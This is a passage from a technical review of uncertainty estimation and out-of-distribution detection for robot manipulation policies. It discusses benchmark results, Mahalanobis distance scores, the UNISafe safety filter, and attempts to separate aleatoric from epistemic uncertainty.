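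Moving an object is one test of epistemic uncertainty. When Keller and colleagues shifted the target object by 10 cm, the AUROC for detecting the change was 0.82 for KV-DEC, 0.76 for KV-CTX and 0.69 for VFD, well below the near-perfect values for an instruction in German. Scene changes that KV-DEC detected only moderately well still lowered the policy's success rate by about 40 percentage points.

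## Distributional uncertainty: situations unlike the training data

A moved object is only one way a kitchen can differ from the training recordings. Some differences, such as a worktop of a different colour, are visible in the first camera image. Others develop only during the rollout, for example when the robot knocks the mug out of place.

### Six kinds of shift

| Shift | Example in the mug task | Visible in the first input? |
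|---|---|---|
| Appearance or camera | A purple tablecloth, or a camera that someone has bumped | Yes |
| Moved objects | The sink is at the left-hand end of the counter | Yes |
| New wording | "Pop that cup next to the basin" | Yes |
| Changed physics | The mug is full, or the gripper pads are worn | Often not |
| New combination of familiar inputs | The usual sentence in a familiar kitchen that has no mug | Only if a detector compares the inputs |
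| States caused by earlier errors | The gripper has wedged the mug against the wall | No |

Benchmarks cover this list unevenly. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, varied seven properties of the LIBERO tasks one at a time. Neither their list nor that of LIBERO-PRO includes mass or friction, so high scores on these benchmarks don't show that a policy can handle a heavier mug. The table gives success rates in per cent for three of the ten policies they tested:

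| What changed | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 76.5 | 97.1 | 94.2 |
| Camera viewpoint | 1.1 | 59.7 | 15.8 |
| Starting pose of the arm | 4.1 | 37.2 | 6.6 |
| Wording | 26.8 | 81.5 | 61.0 |
| Lighting | 4.4 | 85.8 | 79.6 |
| Background | 25.3 | 92.4 | 78.5 |
| Image noise | 19.3 | 76.7 | 79.4 |
| Object layout | 31.6 | 77.1 | 70.4 |

A wrist camera helps a great deal. A version of OpenVLA-OFT without one succeeded in only 16.8% of rollouts with a changed viewpoint. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the main camera but left the wrist camera on, three policies still succeeded 43–67% of the time. The object layout row combines two kinds of change. For several policies, adding objects to the table barely mattered, but moving the target object sharply lowered success.

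More recent policies have different weak points. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 96.2% success with changed starting poses but only 60.9% with changed camera viewpoints, where its best competitor reached about 76%. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that a policy called ABot-M0 succeeds 61% of the time with changed starting poses and 66% with changed viewpoints, compared with about 94% or more for changes in lighting and background. It also warns that the categories differ in difficulty, so a lower score in one doesn't prove a particular weakness in the policy.

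### Memorised movements in LIBERO-PRO

Zhou and colleagues tested what policies do when the scene and the instruction no longer match. In one LIBERO task, the robot has to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When they replaced the bottle with a can of alphabet soup, the policy picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle, the gripper still closed where the bottle usually stood. When they replaced the instruction with "xxx", the arm made nearly the same movement as before and fetched the salad dressing.

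A policy can also fail on a new combination of familiar tasks. In one test, a policy could put a bowl on the stove and could turn the stove on, but it consistently failed when one instruction asked for both.

The success rates of OpenVLA and π0 fell to zero once the target object was more than 0.2 simulator units from its usual place, while π0.5 still succeeded sometimes up to about 0.4 units.

These results date from 2025, and some newer policies do much better. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) and *Video Prediction Policy 2* (2026) both report large gains on moved objects and changed tasks. *An Action Is Worth One Patch* (2026), which introduces a policy called PatchWAM, does not. All values are success rates in per cent, averaged over the four suites:

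| Policy | Objects swap places | Different task | New wording | New object appearance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| π0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 90.5 | 90.5 |
| π0.5 | 20.8 | 0.8 | 95.8 | 96.0 |
| PatchWAM | 8.8 | 5.0 | 96.8 | 80.8 |
| Video Prediction Policy 2 | 42.3 | 47.8 | – | – |
| Reasoning model | 57.5 | 57.4 | 73.3 | 60.2 |

The last two columns are easy to misread, because a policy that ignores the instruction and replays a memorised movement will still succeed when only the wording changes. Zhou and colleagues therefore call the older policies' stability under new wording illusory. Fei and colleagues found direct evidence for this on the LIBERO-Object suite, where OpenVLA-OFT did about as well with a blank instruction as with the original one, but its success fell almost to zero when they asked for a different object in the same scene. The reasoning model solves far more of the changed tasks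 than the older policies, but its success drops more when the wording or the objects' appearance changes.

Part of the low score for changed tasks may come from where the test program gets the instruction. *RageVLA* (2026) cites an independent evaluation of π0.5 in which success on changed tasks was 4% when the program took the instruction from the file name and 26% when it took it from the task definition. Some file names may still describe the old task. Even with instructions from the task definition, π0.5 failed about three times out of four.

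### Errors that create their own shift

A policy can start in a familiar kitchen and still end up in situations unlike its training data, because each error changes the scene and can make the next error more likely.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved how bad this can get. Suppose a task takes $T$ steps and each step has a cost between 0 and 1, for example 1 if the arm is off course. Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that the policy's action differs from the demonstrator's, averaged over the states that the demonstrator visits. If $J$ is the expected total cost, then the learned policy $\hat\pi$ and the demonstrator $\pi^*$ satisfy

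$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon .$$

The square arises because the first error can happen at any of the $T$ steps and can spoil every step after it. If the policy never recovers, the arm is off course at step $t$ with probability $1-(1-\varepsilon)^t$, and summing this over all steps gives roughly $T^2\varepsilon/2$ expected steps off course.

Take a policy that makes an error in one of every 1,000 steps, so $\varepsilon = 0.001$. The table gives the expected number of steps off course:

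| What happens after an error | 100 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---:|---:|
| The arm is back on course at the next step | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| The arm has a 10% chance of recovering at each step | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| The arm never recovers | 4.9 | 18.8 |
| Ross and Bagnell's upper bound | 10 | 40 |

Without recovery, doubling the length of the task nearly quadruples the damage. With even a modest chance of recovery, the damage only doubles.

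The theorem gives a worst case, and a real policy may do much better. $\varepsilon$ covers only the demonstrator's states, so the theorem assumes nothing about how the policy behaves elsewhere. No two continuous movements match exactly, so applying the theorem to them requires a definition of error, such as a hand position more than 1 cm from the demonstrated one.

Predicting actions in chunks of 25 cuts a 100-step task from 100 decisions to four. If a chunk and a single step each had a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error in the task would drop from 9.5% to 0.4%. But predicting 25 actions from one image is harder than predicting one, and the advantage disappears if about 2.5% of chunks are wrong. The arm also moves open-loop during a chunk, so the policy can't correct an error in the first action until the other 24 have finished.

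Closed-loop correction, in which the policy observes the scene again and adjusts, can bring the arm back on course only if the policy has learned what to do from the new state. Demonstrations in which people fumble and recover can teach this. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) proposed a more systematic method, DAgger, in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. The policy runs, an expert labels the states it reaches with the right actions, and training continues on those labels. The policy's task loss in excess of the expert's then grows roughly as $uT\varepsilon$, where $u$ is the most that one mistake can add to the loss if the expert takes over afterwards. For a mug that has moved 5 cm, $u$ is small, but for a bottle that has fallen off the counter it can be as large as $T$, which makes the bound quadratic in $T$ again.

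LIBERO-Plus includes tests that start the arm in a pose where no demonstration starts. This is a rough test of how a policy handles the states its own errors produce, though a pose chosen by a tester may differ from those states. π0's 6.6% success rate suggests that it could rarely recover, but ΔWAM's 96.2% shows that a learned policy can. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) comes closer because it also disturbs the scene during the rollout and studies recovery. Even among its 22 changes made before the rollout, results vary widely. On LIBERO-Goal, OpenVLA-OFT never succeeded under seven of them and succeeded in up to 93% of rollouts under the others.

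### Measuring distance from the training data

One way to detect a shift is to compare the current input with the training inputs. Most methods compare the network's internal features rather than raw pixels, because a small change in light alters every pixel.

The simplest score is the distance from the current input to the nearest training example. It requires no assumption about how the data are distributed, but the program has to store and search all the examples, and a single odd recording makes everything near it seem familiar.

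The Mahalanobis distance instead summarises the training features by their mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$:

$$D(z) = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu)} .$$

Suppose the network has only two features, the apparent size of the mug and how low it sits in the image. Both have mean 0 and variance 1. Mugs near the camera look larger and sit lower, so the two features have a correlation of 0.8:

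$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1} = \frac{1}{0.36}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.8 \\ -0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix} .$$

A mug that looks larger and sits lower than average might have the features $(1, 1)$. An oversized mug at the far end of the counter might have $(1, -1)$. Both points are 1.41 from the mean in ordinary distance, but

$$D(1,1) = \sqrt{\frac{1 - 1.6 + 1}{0.36}} \approx 1.05, \qquad D(1,-1) = \sqrt{\frac{1 + 1.6 + 1}{0.36}} \approx 3.16 .$$

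Each feature of the oversized mug is within the normal range, and only the combination is unusual. If the training features follow a Gaussian distribution, about 57% of training scenes have a larger distance than the first mug, and 0.7% have a larger distance than the second. The logarithm of the Gaussian density equals a constant minus $D^2/2$, so ranking scenes by increasing distance is the same as ranking them by decreasing density.

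A single Gaussian can fail when the data form clusters. If half the recordings come from bright kitchens with features around $(-3, 0)$ and half from dark ones with features around $(3, 0)$, the mean is $(0, 0)$. A scene whose features fall there has a Mahalanobis distance of zero even though no recording resembles it. A Gaussian mixture model avoids this error by fitting several Gaussians and measuring the distance to the closest one. The nearest-neighbour distance also avoids it.

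### When different scenes have the same features

All of these scores depend on the network giving unfamiliar inputs different features from familiar ones. Training doesn't guarantee this. If a policy can imitate every demonstration without looking at the left side of the counter, its features may be almost the same whether that side is empty or has a laptop on it. Keller and colleagues call this loss of differences feature collapse, and no distance score computed from the collapsed features can recover the lost differences.

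Averaging the tokens makes the problem worse. If the laptop changes four of SmolVLA's 64 tokens for a camera frame by one unit each, the average of all 64 changes by only 0.06 units. Other training methods can help preserve distances between inputs, but they change the policy, so a developer can't simply apply them to a finished policy.

Features can also exaggerate a difference. In Keller and colleagues' tests, the detector on the raw instruction could always separate the original sentence from a copy with a single typo in a word that didn't name an object. Their policy was trained on only ten tasks, each with its own instruction, so any new sentence was far from all ten instructions.

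### Unfamiliar but safe, familiar but unsafe

Distance from the training data and danger are different quantities, and all four combinations occur:

| | The policy copes | The policy fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Unfamiliar** | There is a purple tablecloth on the counter | A laptop lies on the usual route |
| **Familiar** | The usual mug stands in the usual place | The mug is full of hot coffee, which the camera can't see |

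The usefulness of an alarm for unfamiliar inputs depends on the policy as well as the detector. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 92.4% of LIBERO-Plus scenes with new backgrounds, so if a monitor stopped the robot whenever it detected a new background, about 92 of every 100 stops would interrupt a rollout that was going to succeed. The original OpenVLA failed in 99% of scenes with changed viewpoints, so nearly every stop triggered by a changed viewpoint would interrupt a rollout that was going to fail.

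Lee and Har found the same inconsistency for π0.5. A distance score based on clusters of training features predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.948 when the environment changed in LIBERO-Spatial, but 0.362 when the objects' appearance changed in LIBERO-10. In the second case, successful rollouts usually scored as farther from the training data than failed ones.

Failures in familiar scenes are also common. When Keller and colleagues trained SmolVLA on all ten LIBERO-10 tasks, the policy failed in 21% of its attempts from unaltered starting scenes. A perfect detector of unfamiliar scenes would have missed all of those failures. It would also miss dangerous habits learned from the training data, such as carrying hot drinks close behind people if demonstrators regularly did so.

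### Act, Think or Abstain

Izzo, Bardaro and Matteucci (2026), in *Act, Think or Abstain*, use distance scores to decide whether a robot should start a task at all. Their system takes features from a policy's vision-language backbone at the first time step, leaves the policy unchanged, and computes three kinds of score:

- The visual score uses 768 image features, averaged over the image patches and cameras, and responds to new scenes.
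- The text score uses 960 features of the instruction, which the network processes without the images, and is meant to capture ambiguous language.
- The fused score uses both sets of features side by side and can respond to an instruction that doesn't fit the scene.

The fused features have 1,728 dimensions, so their covariance matrix would contain about 1.5 million distinct numbers. The system compresses the features to 64 dimensions, which reduces that number to 2,080. It then fits a mixture of three Gaussians and uses the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest Gaussian. For images, Izzo and colleagues also tried the nearest-neighbour distance. They didn't use it for text because the training instructions are so repetitive that tiny changes in wording produce large scores.

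A small network maps the scores to one of three decisions. If the decision is "Act", the robot starts the policy. If it is "Abstain", the robot refuses the task. If it is "Think", the robot prompts the vision-language model to describe the scene and break the task into steps, adds the output to the instruction and recomputes the scores. If the new decision still isn't "Act", the robot abstains. In the mug example, the added text might give the positions of both mugs and the bottle, but it can't reveal which mug the owner meant because the robot doesn't ask her.

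The small network learns "Act" from rollouts in which the policy succeeded and "Abstain" from rollouts in which it failed, so "in-distribution" here roughly means "like the policy's earlier successes". This partly avoids the mismatch between unfamiliar and unsafe situations, but developers have to record failures first. There were no real examples of "Think", so Izzo and colleagues created them by blending the features of successes and failures in random proportions. They drew these proportions from a distribution that favours extremes, and in about 41% of the blends, at least 90% of the mix comes from one of the two.

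They compared the scores by macro F1, which combines the precision and recall of each decision and averages over the three decisions:

| Input to the decision network | SmolVLA | π0 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Text score | 54.8 | 55.0 |
| Nearest-neighbour visual score | 73.9 | 74.6 |
| Gaussian visual score | 84.3 | 85.9 |
| Gaussian fused score | 85.8 | 87.5 |
| All four scores | 71.4 | 73.3 |

Most of the useful information is visual, and the fused score adds only 1.5 points. The best version uses only the fused score, so it can't show whether the scene, the wording or their combination caused a refusal. Adding the separate scores made the decisions worse.

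On LIBERO and LIBERO-PRO, the system refused 682 of 1,440 rollouts with the two policies, and 641 of these would have failed. Under the hardest changes, when objects moved or the task changed, it refused 236 of SmolVLA's 240 rollouts, but SmolVLA had succeeded in only two of 240 without the system, so always refusing would have done about as well. π0's results are more informative because the system let it run 45 of 240 rollouts under the same changes, and its success rate rose in every suite.

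The system reached a balanced accuracy of 0.84 on LIBERO and 0.94 on LIBERO-PRO when used as a yes-or-no failure detector for π0. SAFE, a detector that also learns from a policy's internal features, reached 0.76 and 0.90. Scores may be higher on LIBERO-PRO partly because the types of change that almost always cause failure are easy to recognise.

Izzo and colleagues also tested a real arm, with 30 rollouts for each of three levels of difficulty:

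| Tasks | Success without the system | Success with it | Refusals | Refusals that prevented a failure |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Familiar | 90.0% | 96.7% | 0 | 0 |
| Familiar, with new objects nearby | 36.7% | 50.0% | 15 | 11 |
| Missing objects or ambiguous instructions | 6.7% | 13.3% | 25 | 23 |

A gain of 6.7 percentage points amounts to only two rollouts. About one in four refusals in the middle row was unnecessary, as we would expect in scenes that are unusual but often manageable.

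The system makes this decision only once, before the arm moves, and it adds a delay of about half a second, or 1.6 seconds with "Think". If the person at the counter steps into the arm's path two seconds later, or if the policy's own errors push the mug out of place, the score doesn't change.

### UNISafe: avoiding actions with unfamiliar consequences

An alternative is to check each action before the robot carries it out. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, Conference on Robot Learning, 2025) presents UNISafe, which does this. UNISafe is a safety filter, a program that lets a policy's action through if it seems safe and replaces it otherwise.

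UNISafe relies on a world model that predicts how an action will change the scene, in a compressed form $z$ called the latent state. A classifier $\ell(z)$, trained on recorded successes and failures, is negative if something has gone wrong, such as a fallen bottle. The filter then computes how safe the robot can remain if it does its best from now on. Leaving out a discount factor used in training, this safety value is

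$$V(z) = \min\Big\{\ell(z),\; \max_a V(z')\Big\},$$

where $z'$ is the predicted state after action $a$. The minimum makes $V$ negative if even the best sequence of actions leads to a failure at some point. If the policy's next action would bring $V$ close to zero, the filter substitutes the safest action it knows.

The world model is the weak point. In a demonstration with a simulated car, the training images never showed the car entering one of two danger zones. When the model predicted what would happen there, it produced an image of the car somewhere safe instead. A filter that relies on this prediction will let the car drive into the danger zone.

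Seo and colleagues therefore treat unpredictable consequences as failures. They train an ensemble to predict the next latent state and measure its disagreement $u$ with the epistemic term of the entropy formula. They use Rényi entropy, which they can calculate exactly for the Gaussians that the members predict. The filter then replaces $\ell(z)$ with

$$\tilde\ell(z,u) = \min\{\ell(z),\; \kappa(\epsilon-u)\},$$

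where $\epsilon$ is the highest acceptable disagreement and $\kappa$ a scaling constant. Suppose the policy wants to carry the mug over the laptop, and the world model predicts a safe result with $\ell = 0.6$. If $u = 1.4$, $\epsilon = 1$ and $\kappa = 1$, the new value is $\min(0.6, -0.4) = -0.4$, and the filter treats the movement as a failure.

A conformal method sets the threshold $\epsilon$ from recordings that the world model didn't train on. This calibration limits only the rate of false alarms. In a test with the simulated car, the filter recognised 95% of the unsafe states with the calibrated threshold, but 43% when the threshold was raised by 0.3.

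In the same test, a density score on the predicted latent state alone detected only 56% of the unsafe states, because the model had mapped unfamiliar situations to familiar-looking predictions (feature collapse). When the score also took the action into account, it detected 87%.

In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without toppling the top one. The task policy had learned by reinforcement learning, and each filter faced 1,000 starting positions:

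| Filter | Success | Failure | Out of time | Actions replaced |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Known failures and low density | 66% | 24% | 10% | 28% |
| Known failures and variance of the ensemble | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

UNISafe had a third fewer failures than the filter that covered only recorded failures, but it replaced about five times as many actions. The variance filter had slightly fewer failures than UNISafe but often did not finish the task. Seo and colleagues say the variance filter is cautious because it does not separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. That explanation is open to question, because the filter's score is the variance of the ensemble members' mean predictions, which is the epistemic term in the usual variance formula.

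The researchers also tested UNISafe on a real arm playing Jenga, after training it on 720 recorded trajectories, 90 of them failures. A person controlled the arm, and the filter allowed careful movements but intervened when erratic ones threatened the tower. When the researchers replayed 50 action sequences that had originally toppled the tower, it fell less often with UNISafe than with the filter for known failures.

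None of these experiments used a VLA policy. The filter needs only the observation and the proposed action, so it could in principle check a VLA's actions, but the world model would have to cover many more tasks than pulling blocks from a tower. Seo and colleagues also assume that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state and that no unknown disturbances or visual distractions appear during operation. In the kitchen, a person reaching across the counter would violate the second assumption.

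## Whether the three kinds can be measured separately, and whether it helps

To match its response to the kind of uncertainty it faces, a robot needs a score for each kind that doesn't also measure the others. Most studies of whether such scores exist use image classifiers or language models, and many of the scores they test fail to isolate one kind.

### Correlated estimates on ImageNet

In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) tested twelve methods, including ensembles, that give a range of predictions for each image. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, they used the entropy formula to split each method's uncertainty into an aleatoric and an epistemic part. The rank correlation between the two parts was between 0.78 and 0.99, depending on the method. Images that scored high on one therefore tended to score high on the other,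 which suggests that the parts weren't measuring different things. On CIFAR-10, a smaller image dataset, the correlation was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve methods.

Some correlation is unavoidable because ImageNet contains relatively few ambiguous images, so a model should have more uncertainty of both kinds about them. Mucsányi and colleagues estimated that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45. They also found a correlation of only 0.15 between the Mahalanobis distance from the training features and the uncertainty of an ordinary network. So two separately designed scores can be much less correlated than the two terms of the entropy formula, which barely differ.

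The Mahalanobis score was unrelated to disagreement among the people who labelled the images, and it recognised corrupted images best. However, it was the only method trained on corruptions of the same strength as those in the test, and its lead disappeared when the corruptions were one level stronger.

### Four conditions for a separate score

Two scores can be highly correlated even if they measure different things. The dark corners of a kitchen might produce noisier images and appear in fewer demonstrations, so two scores that each measured their own kind of uncertainty perfectly would both be high there. De Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, a revision of a 2024 study. They propose varying the causes and checking how the scores change.

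Let $U_a$ and $U_e$ be the true aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, and $u_a$ and $u_e$ their estimates. Two conditions require $u_a$ to rise with $U_a$ and $u_e$ to rise with $U_e$. The other two require each estimate to stay level when only the other kind of uncertainty changes. Many evaluations check only the first two conditions. A developer could pass such an evaluation by reporting the total uncertainty as both estimates, because the total rises with either kind.

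The true values are unobservable, so de Jong and colleagues changed the training data. To vary epistemic uncertainty, they trained on between 1% and 100% of the images. To vary aleatoric uncertainty, they gave between 0% and 100% of the images random labels. The loss of accuracy in each experiment stands in for the true uncertainty. With $\rho$ for the correlation, their disentanglement error is

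$$\text{UDE} = \tfrac14\Big(|\rho(u_a,U_a)-1| + |\rho(u_e,U_e)-1| + |\rho(u_a,U_e)| + |\rho(u_e,U_a)|\Big).$$

Perfect separation gives 0. If both estimates are simply the total and all four correlations equal 1, the error is 0.5. The table shows the terms for three ensembles that use the entropy formula:

| Departure from the ideal | ImageNet, trained from scratch | CIFAR-10, trained from scratch | CIFAR-10, fine-tuned |
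|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Aleatoric estimate fails to follow label noise | 0.001 | 0.073 | 0.025 |
| Epistemic estimate fails to follow lack of data | 0.026 | 0.042 | 0.266 |
| Aleatoric estimate changes with lack of data | 0.947 | 0.902 | above 0.9 |
| Epistemic estimate changes with label noise | 0.015 | 0.312 | above 0.9 |
| Disentanglement error | 0.248 | 0.332 | 0.545 |

On ImageNet, the epistemic estimate met both of its conditions, which weakens the conclusion that the entropy formula can't separate anything. The aleatoric estimate still changed a lot with the amount of data.

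The fine-tuned ensemble did slightly worse than reporting the total uncertainty twice. Its three networks started from the same pretrained weights and produced very small epistemic estimates. The VFD ensembles of Römer and colleagues also start from one pretrained policy, so the good result on ImageNet may not apply to them. A tester could check this by making the demonstrators' routes more varied, keeping the number of demonstrations fixed, and seeing whether VFD stays about the same.

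The formula is also limited because the sum of its two terms has a fixed maximum. If every member of an ensemble gives each of two routes 50% for lack of training data, the aleatoric term reaches that maximum and the epistemic term is zero.

These experiments also measure averages over datasets. A robot needs a correct split for each input, and De Jong and colleagues warn that a good average doesn't guarantee one.

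### Conflicting definitions and ambiguous questions

Better estimators won't help if researchers disagree about what to estimate. *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025), a paper on language-model agents, gives an example in which training leaves only two plausible models, which contradict each other. In the mug task, these could be "always go left" and "always go right". If epistemic uncertainty means disagreement between plausible models, it is at its maximum of 1 bit. If it means the number of plausible models, it is close to its minimum, because only two remain. If it means distance from the training data, it depends on how many similar scenes the demonstrations contain.

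Kirchhof and colleagues also argue that the labels lose their meaning in conversation, because uncertainty about a vague request stays reducible as long as the agent can ask another question. They suggest studying missing information in a request separately.

These objections make it risky to reuse a label from one paper in another, but they don't rule out separating the kinds of uncertainty under one fixed definition. Kirchhof and colleagues still consider the two terms useful, for example when choosing training data, and ask researchers to state exactly what they mean by them.

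Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) found in *The Illusion of Certainty* that uncertainty estimators for language models work well on unambiguous questions but become almost random on ambiguous ones. This is probably because even a well-informed model should give varied answers to an ambiguous question, so varied answers no longer indicate a lack of knowledge, as with the two safe routes past the bottle.

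Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026), in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, cite this result and propose an estimator that needs no ensemble. Their epistemic estimate is the squared length of the gradient, which measures how much the prediction would change if the weights changed slightly. Their aleatoric estimate is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted probability. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions with several plausible but conflicting answers, the two estimates together predicted correct answers with an AUROC of 0.63, the highest in the comparison. On TriviaQA, which tests factual recall, they were close to chance. An AUROC of 0.63 is still weak, and it would be hard to build an alarm on a score whose reliability depends so much on the type of question.

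### CREDENCE: a separate training signal for each score

If two terms of one formula tend to be correlated, a developer can instead train two scores on different signals. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues, 2026) does this for text with a classifier called CREDENCE. A language model turns a restaurant review into features, and five small networks, or heads, each use them to estimate the probability of concepts such as "the service was good". The lowest and highest estimates form an interval, hence "credal" in the name, and the variance between the heads is the epistemic score. A separate head is trained on disagreements between human annotators and outputs the aleatoric score.

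On one set of reviews, the aleatoric score had a rank correlation of 0.785 with the share of annotators who answered "unknown". Without the extra head, that correlation dropped to 0.356, while the epistemic score's correlation with the classifier's errors barely changed, from 0.287 to 0.285. Increasing the number of ordinary heads from three to 15 raised the epistemic correlation from 0.189 to 0.312, while the aleatoric one stayed at about 0.78.

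Different parameters can learn to respond to the same inputs, so using separate parameters doesn't prevent the scores from collapsing into one, contrary to what Mukherjee and colleagues conclude. Unusual slang, for example, could lead annotators to choose "unknown" and also make the heads disagree. Adding or removing heads changes the model, whereas the test by de Jong and colleagues changes the cause of the uncertainty.

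Separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty did help find errors. The classifier correctly labeled 56.6% of reviews with a high epistemic and a low aleatoric score, and 85.7% of reviews with a low epistemic and a high aleatoric score. An alarm based on the sum of the two scores could have flagged both groups.

Mukherjee and colleagues report that correcting the five concepts with the highest aleatoric scores raised accuracy by 18.7 percentage points, while correcting the five with the highest epistemic scores raised it by 6.4 points. This result is harder to interpret because the reviews have only four concepts, so correcting five should correct all of them in both cases.

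To copy this method, a robot developer would need labels that show how much people disagree, because a demonstration records only one person's choice. The developer could collect these labels by asking ten people to look at the same table and say which mug the owner means.

### TRIAGE: a separate response for each score

Robot experiments can test whether measuring the kinds of uncertainty separately leads to better actions. *TRIAGE* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated arm that lifts a cube. The arm's controller is a small network whose input is 36 numbers, including joint positions and speeds and the cube's position. It receives no images or language, so it isn't a VLA policy.

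The "aleatoric" score is the Mahalanobis distance between the current readings and readings from normal operation. If it exceeds the 95th percentile of its normal values, the system replaces the readings with cleaner ones.

For the "epistemic" score, five networks predict how the readings will change after each action. The score is the typical size of the error in their average prediction:

$$\sigma_{\text{epis}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|\mathcal G|}\sum_{j\in\mathcal G}\big(\bar f_j - \Delta o_j\big)^2},$$

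where $\bar f_j$ is the predicted change in reading $j$, $\Delta o_j$ the observed change, and $\mathcal G$ the set of readings that the networks can predict reasonably well. Unlike the epistemic term in the entropy formula, this score doesn't measure disagreement between the five networks. It rises when a heavy cube moves less than expected, for example. The networks also train on noisy readings paired with the true changes, which should make them insensitive to sensor noise. When the score exceeds its threshold, the controller reduces its action by 30%.

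Kumar and colleagues set this threshold from a short normal run on the robot. A threshold set from the original training data would have triggered the alarm on more than 98% of normal steps.

They added sensor noise, doubled the mass of the cube, or did both. The pooled controller cleans the readings and reduces the action whenever either score is too high. Each success rate, in per cent, comes from 1,000 attempts:

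| Controller | Normal | Sensor noise | Heavy cube | Both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Unaided | 100.0 | 63.8 | 72.4 | 44.6 |
| Always cleans the readings | 97.4 | 89.2 | 64.8 | 57.3 |
| Always reduces the action | 88.6 | 58.4 | 78.3 | 50.2 |
| Pooled | 96.8 | 80.6 | 70.1 | 59.4 |
| Separate responses | 99.6 | 94.2 | 84.2 | 80.4 |

The wrong response lowered success compared with the unaided controller. Reducing the action when the sensors were noisy lowered it by 5.4 points, and cleaning the sensor readings when the cube was heavy lowered it by 7.6 points.

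### How much of the gain comes from separation

The cleaning step would be impossible on a real robot because it uses the simulator's true state. It adds five fresh samples of sensor noise to that state and averages the results. Kumar and colleagues chose this so that their results wouldn't depend on a particular denoising method, and they suggest a Kalman filter or a learned denoiser for real robots. These would probably recover less information, so 80.4% is likely too high an estimate for a real robot.

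The same cleaning step also puts the pooled controller at a disadvantage. When only the cube is heavy, the readings are already correct, and cleaning them adds noise. A real filter might leave good readings nearly unchanged, so unnecessary cleaning would do less harm.

Under both disturbances, the readings score was high enough to set off its alarm on 84.6% of steps, and the physics score on 13.8%. If the two alarms were independent, at least one would go off on about 87% of steps. The pooled controller would then have weakened the arm on most steps, while the controller with separate responses did so on about one in seven. This difference may explain much of the 21-point gap. With a reduction of 15% instead of 30%, the pooled controller's success rose from 59.4% to 63.2%.

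A fairer comparison would include a controller that always cleans the readings and reduces the action only when the physics score is high. None of the five controllers did this, so the experiment doesn't show whether the readings score is necessary.

Cleaning the sensor readings at every step gave 89.2% success, but the controller with separate responses reached 94.2% while cleaning them on only about 85% of steps. This is puzzling because sensor noise affected every step. With 1,000 attempts each, a 5-point gap is unlikely to be chance.

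The best evidence for separation is how often each score crossed its threshold:

| Disturbance | Readings score too high | Physics score too high |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 4.8% of steps | under 1% |
| Sensor noise | 85.2% | 1.8% |
| Heavy cube | 6.1% | 12.4% |
| Both | 84.6% | 13.8% |

Each score responded mainly to one disturbance, but it is unclear why the physics score stayed low under sensor noise. Training can make a prediction robust to noise, but the observed change in the formula is still calculated from noisy sensor readings. If two successive joint readings each have independent noise of 0.05, their difference has noise of about 0.07. The cleaning step may have removed enough of this noise to keep the score low.

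Kumar and colleagues also cite a correlation of 0.048 between their two kinds of score. That number comes from 21,324 detections in videos of pedestrians, where they used the scores to choose between small and large detection networks, so it doesn't describe the robot arm. A low correlation also wouldn't prove that the labels are right, because independent random scores would be uncorrelated too.

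### One quantity under several labels

The readings score doesn't measure aleatoric uncertainty in the sense used here. Noise present in normal operation widens the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, so it doesn't raise the score. But an unfamiliar cube position can raise the score even when the sensors are perfect. The system would then try to clean a correct reading, when more training with cubes in that position might be the better remedy.

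A heavier cube is also a distribution shift, because it changes the physics. TRIAGE therefore distinguishes two types of distribution shift, one in the readings and one in how the world responds to an action. This distinction can be very useful to a robot, but it doesn't show that aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty can be separated.

Labels conflict for other quantities too. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the uncertainty from an ambiguous prompt inherently aleatoric because even a perfect model couldn't resolve it.

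| Quantity | One label | A conflicting label |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from normal or training inputs | Aleatoric, for Kumar and colleagues | Epistemic, for Mucsányi and colleagues |
| Mutual information | Epistemic, for Depeweg and colleagues | Distributional, for Malinin and Gales in 2018 |
| Uncertainty from an ambiguous request | Aleatoric, for the 2025 survey of language models | Dependent on the chance to ask, for Kirchhof and colleagues |
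| Error from a family of models that is too simple | Aleatoric, if the family is fixed | Epistemic, if a better family could replace it |

### What a label must show

A safety argument that relies on a label needs evidence that the score rises with the cause it is named after and stays level when other causes change. De Jong and colleagues state this for two kinds of uncertainty. Extending their conditions to three kinds gives nine checks. In the mug task, they could look like this:

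| Change | Aleatoric score | Epistemic score | Distributional score |
|---|---|---|---|
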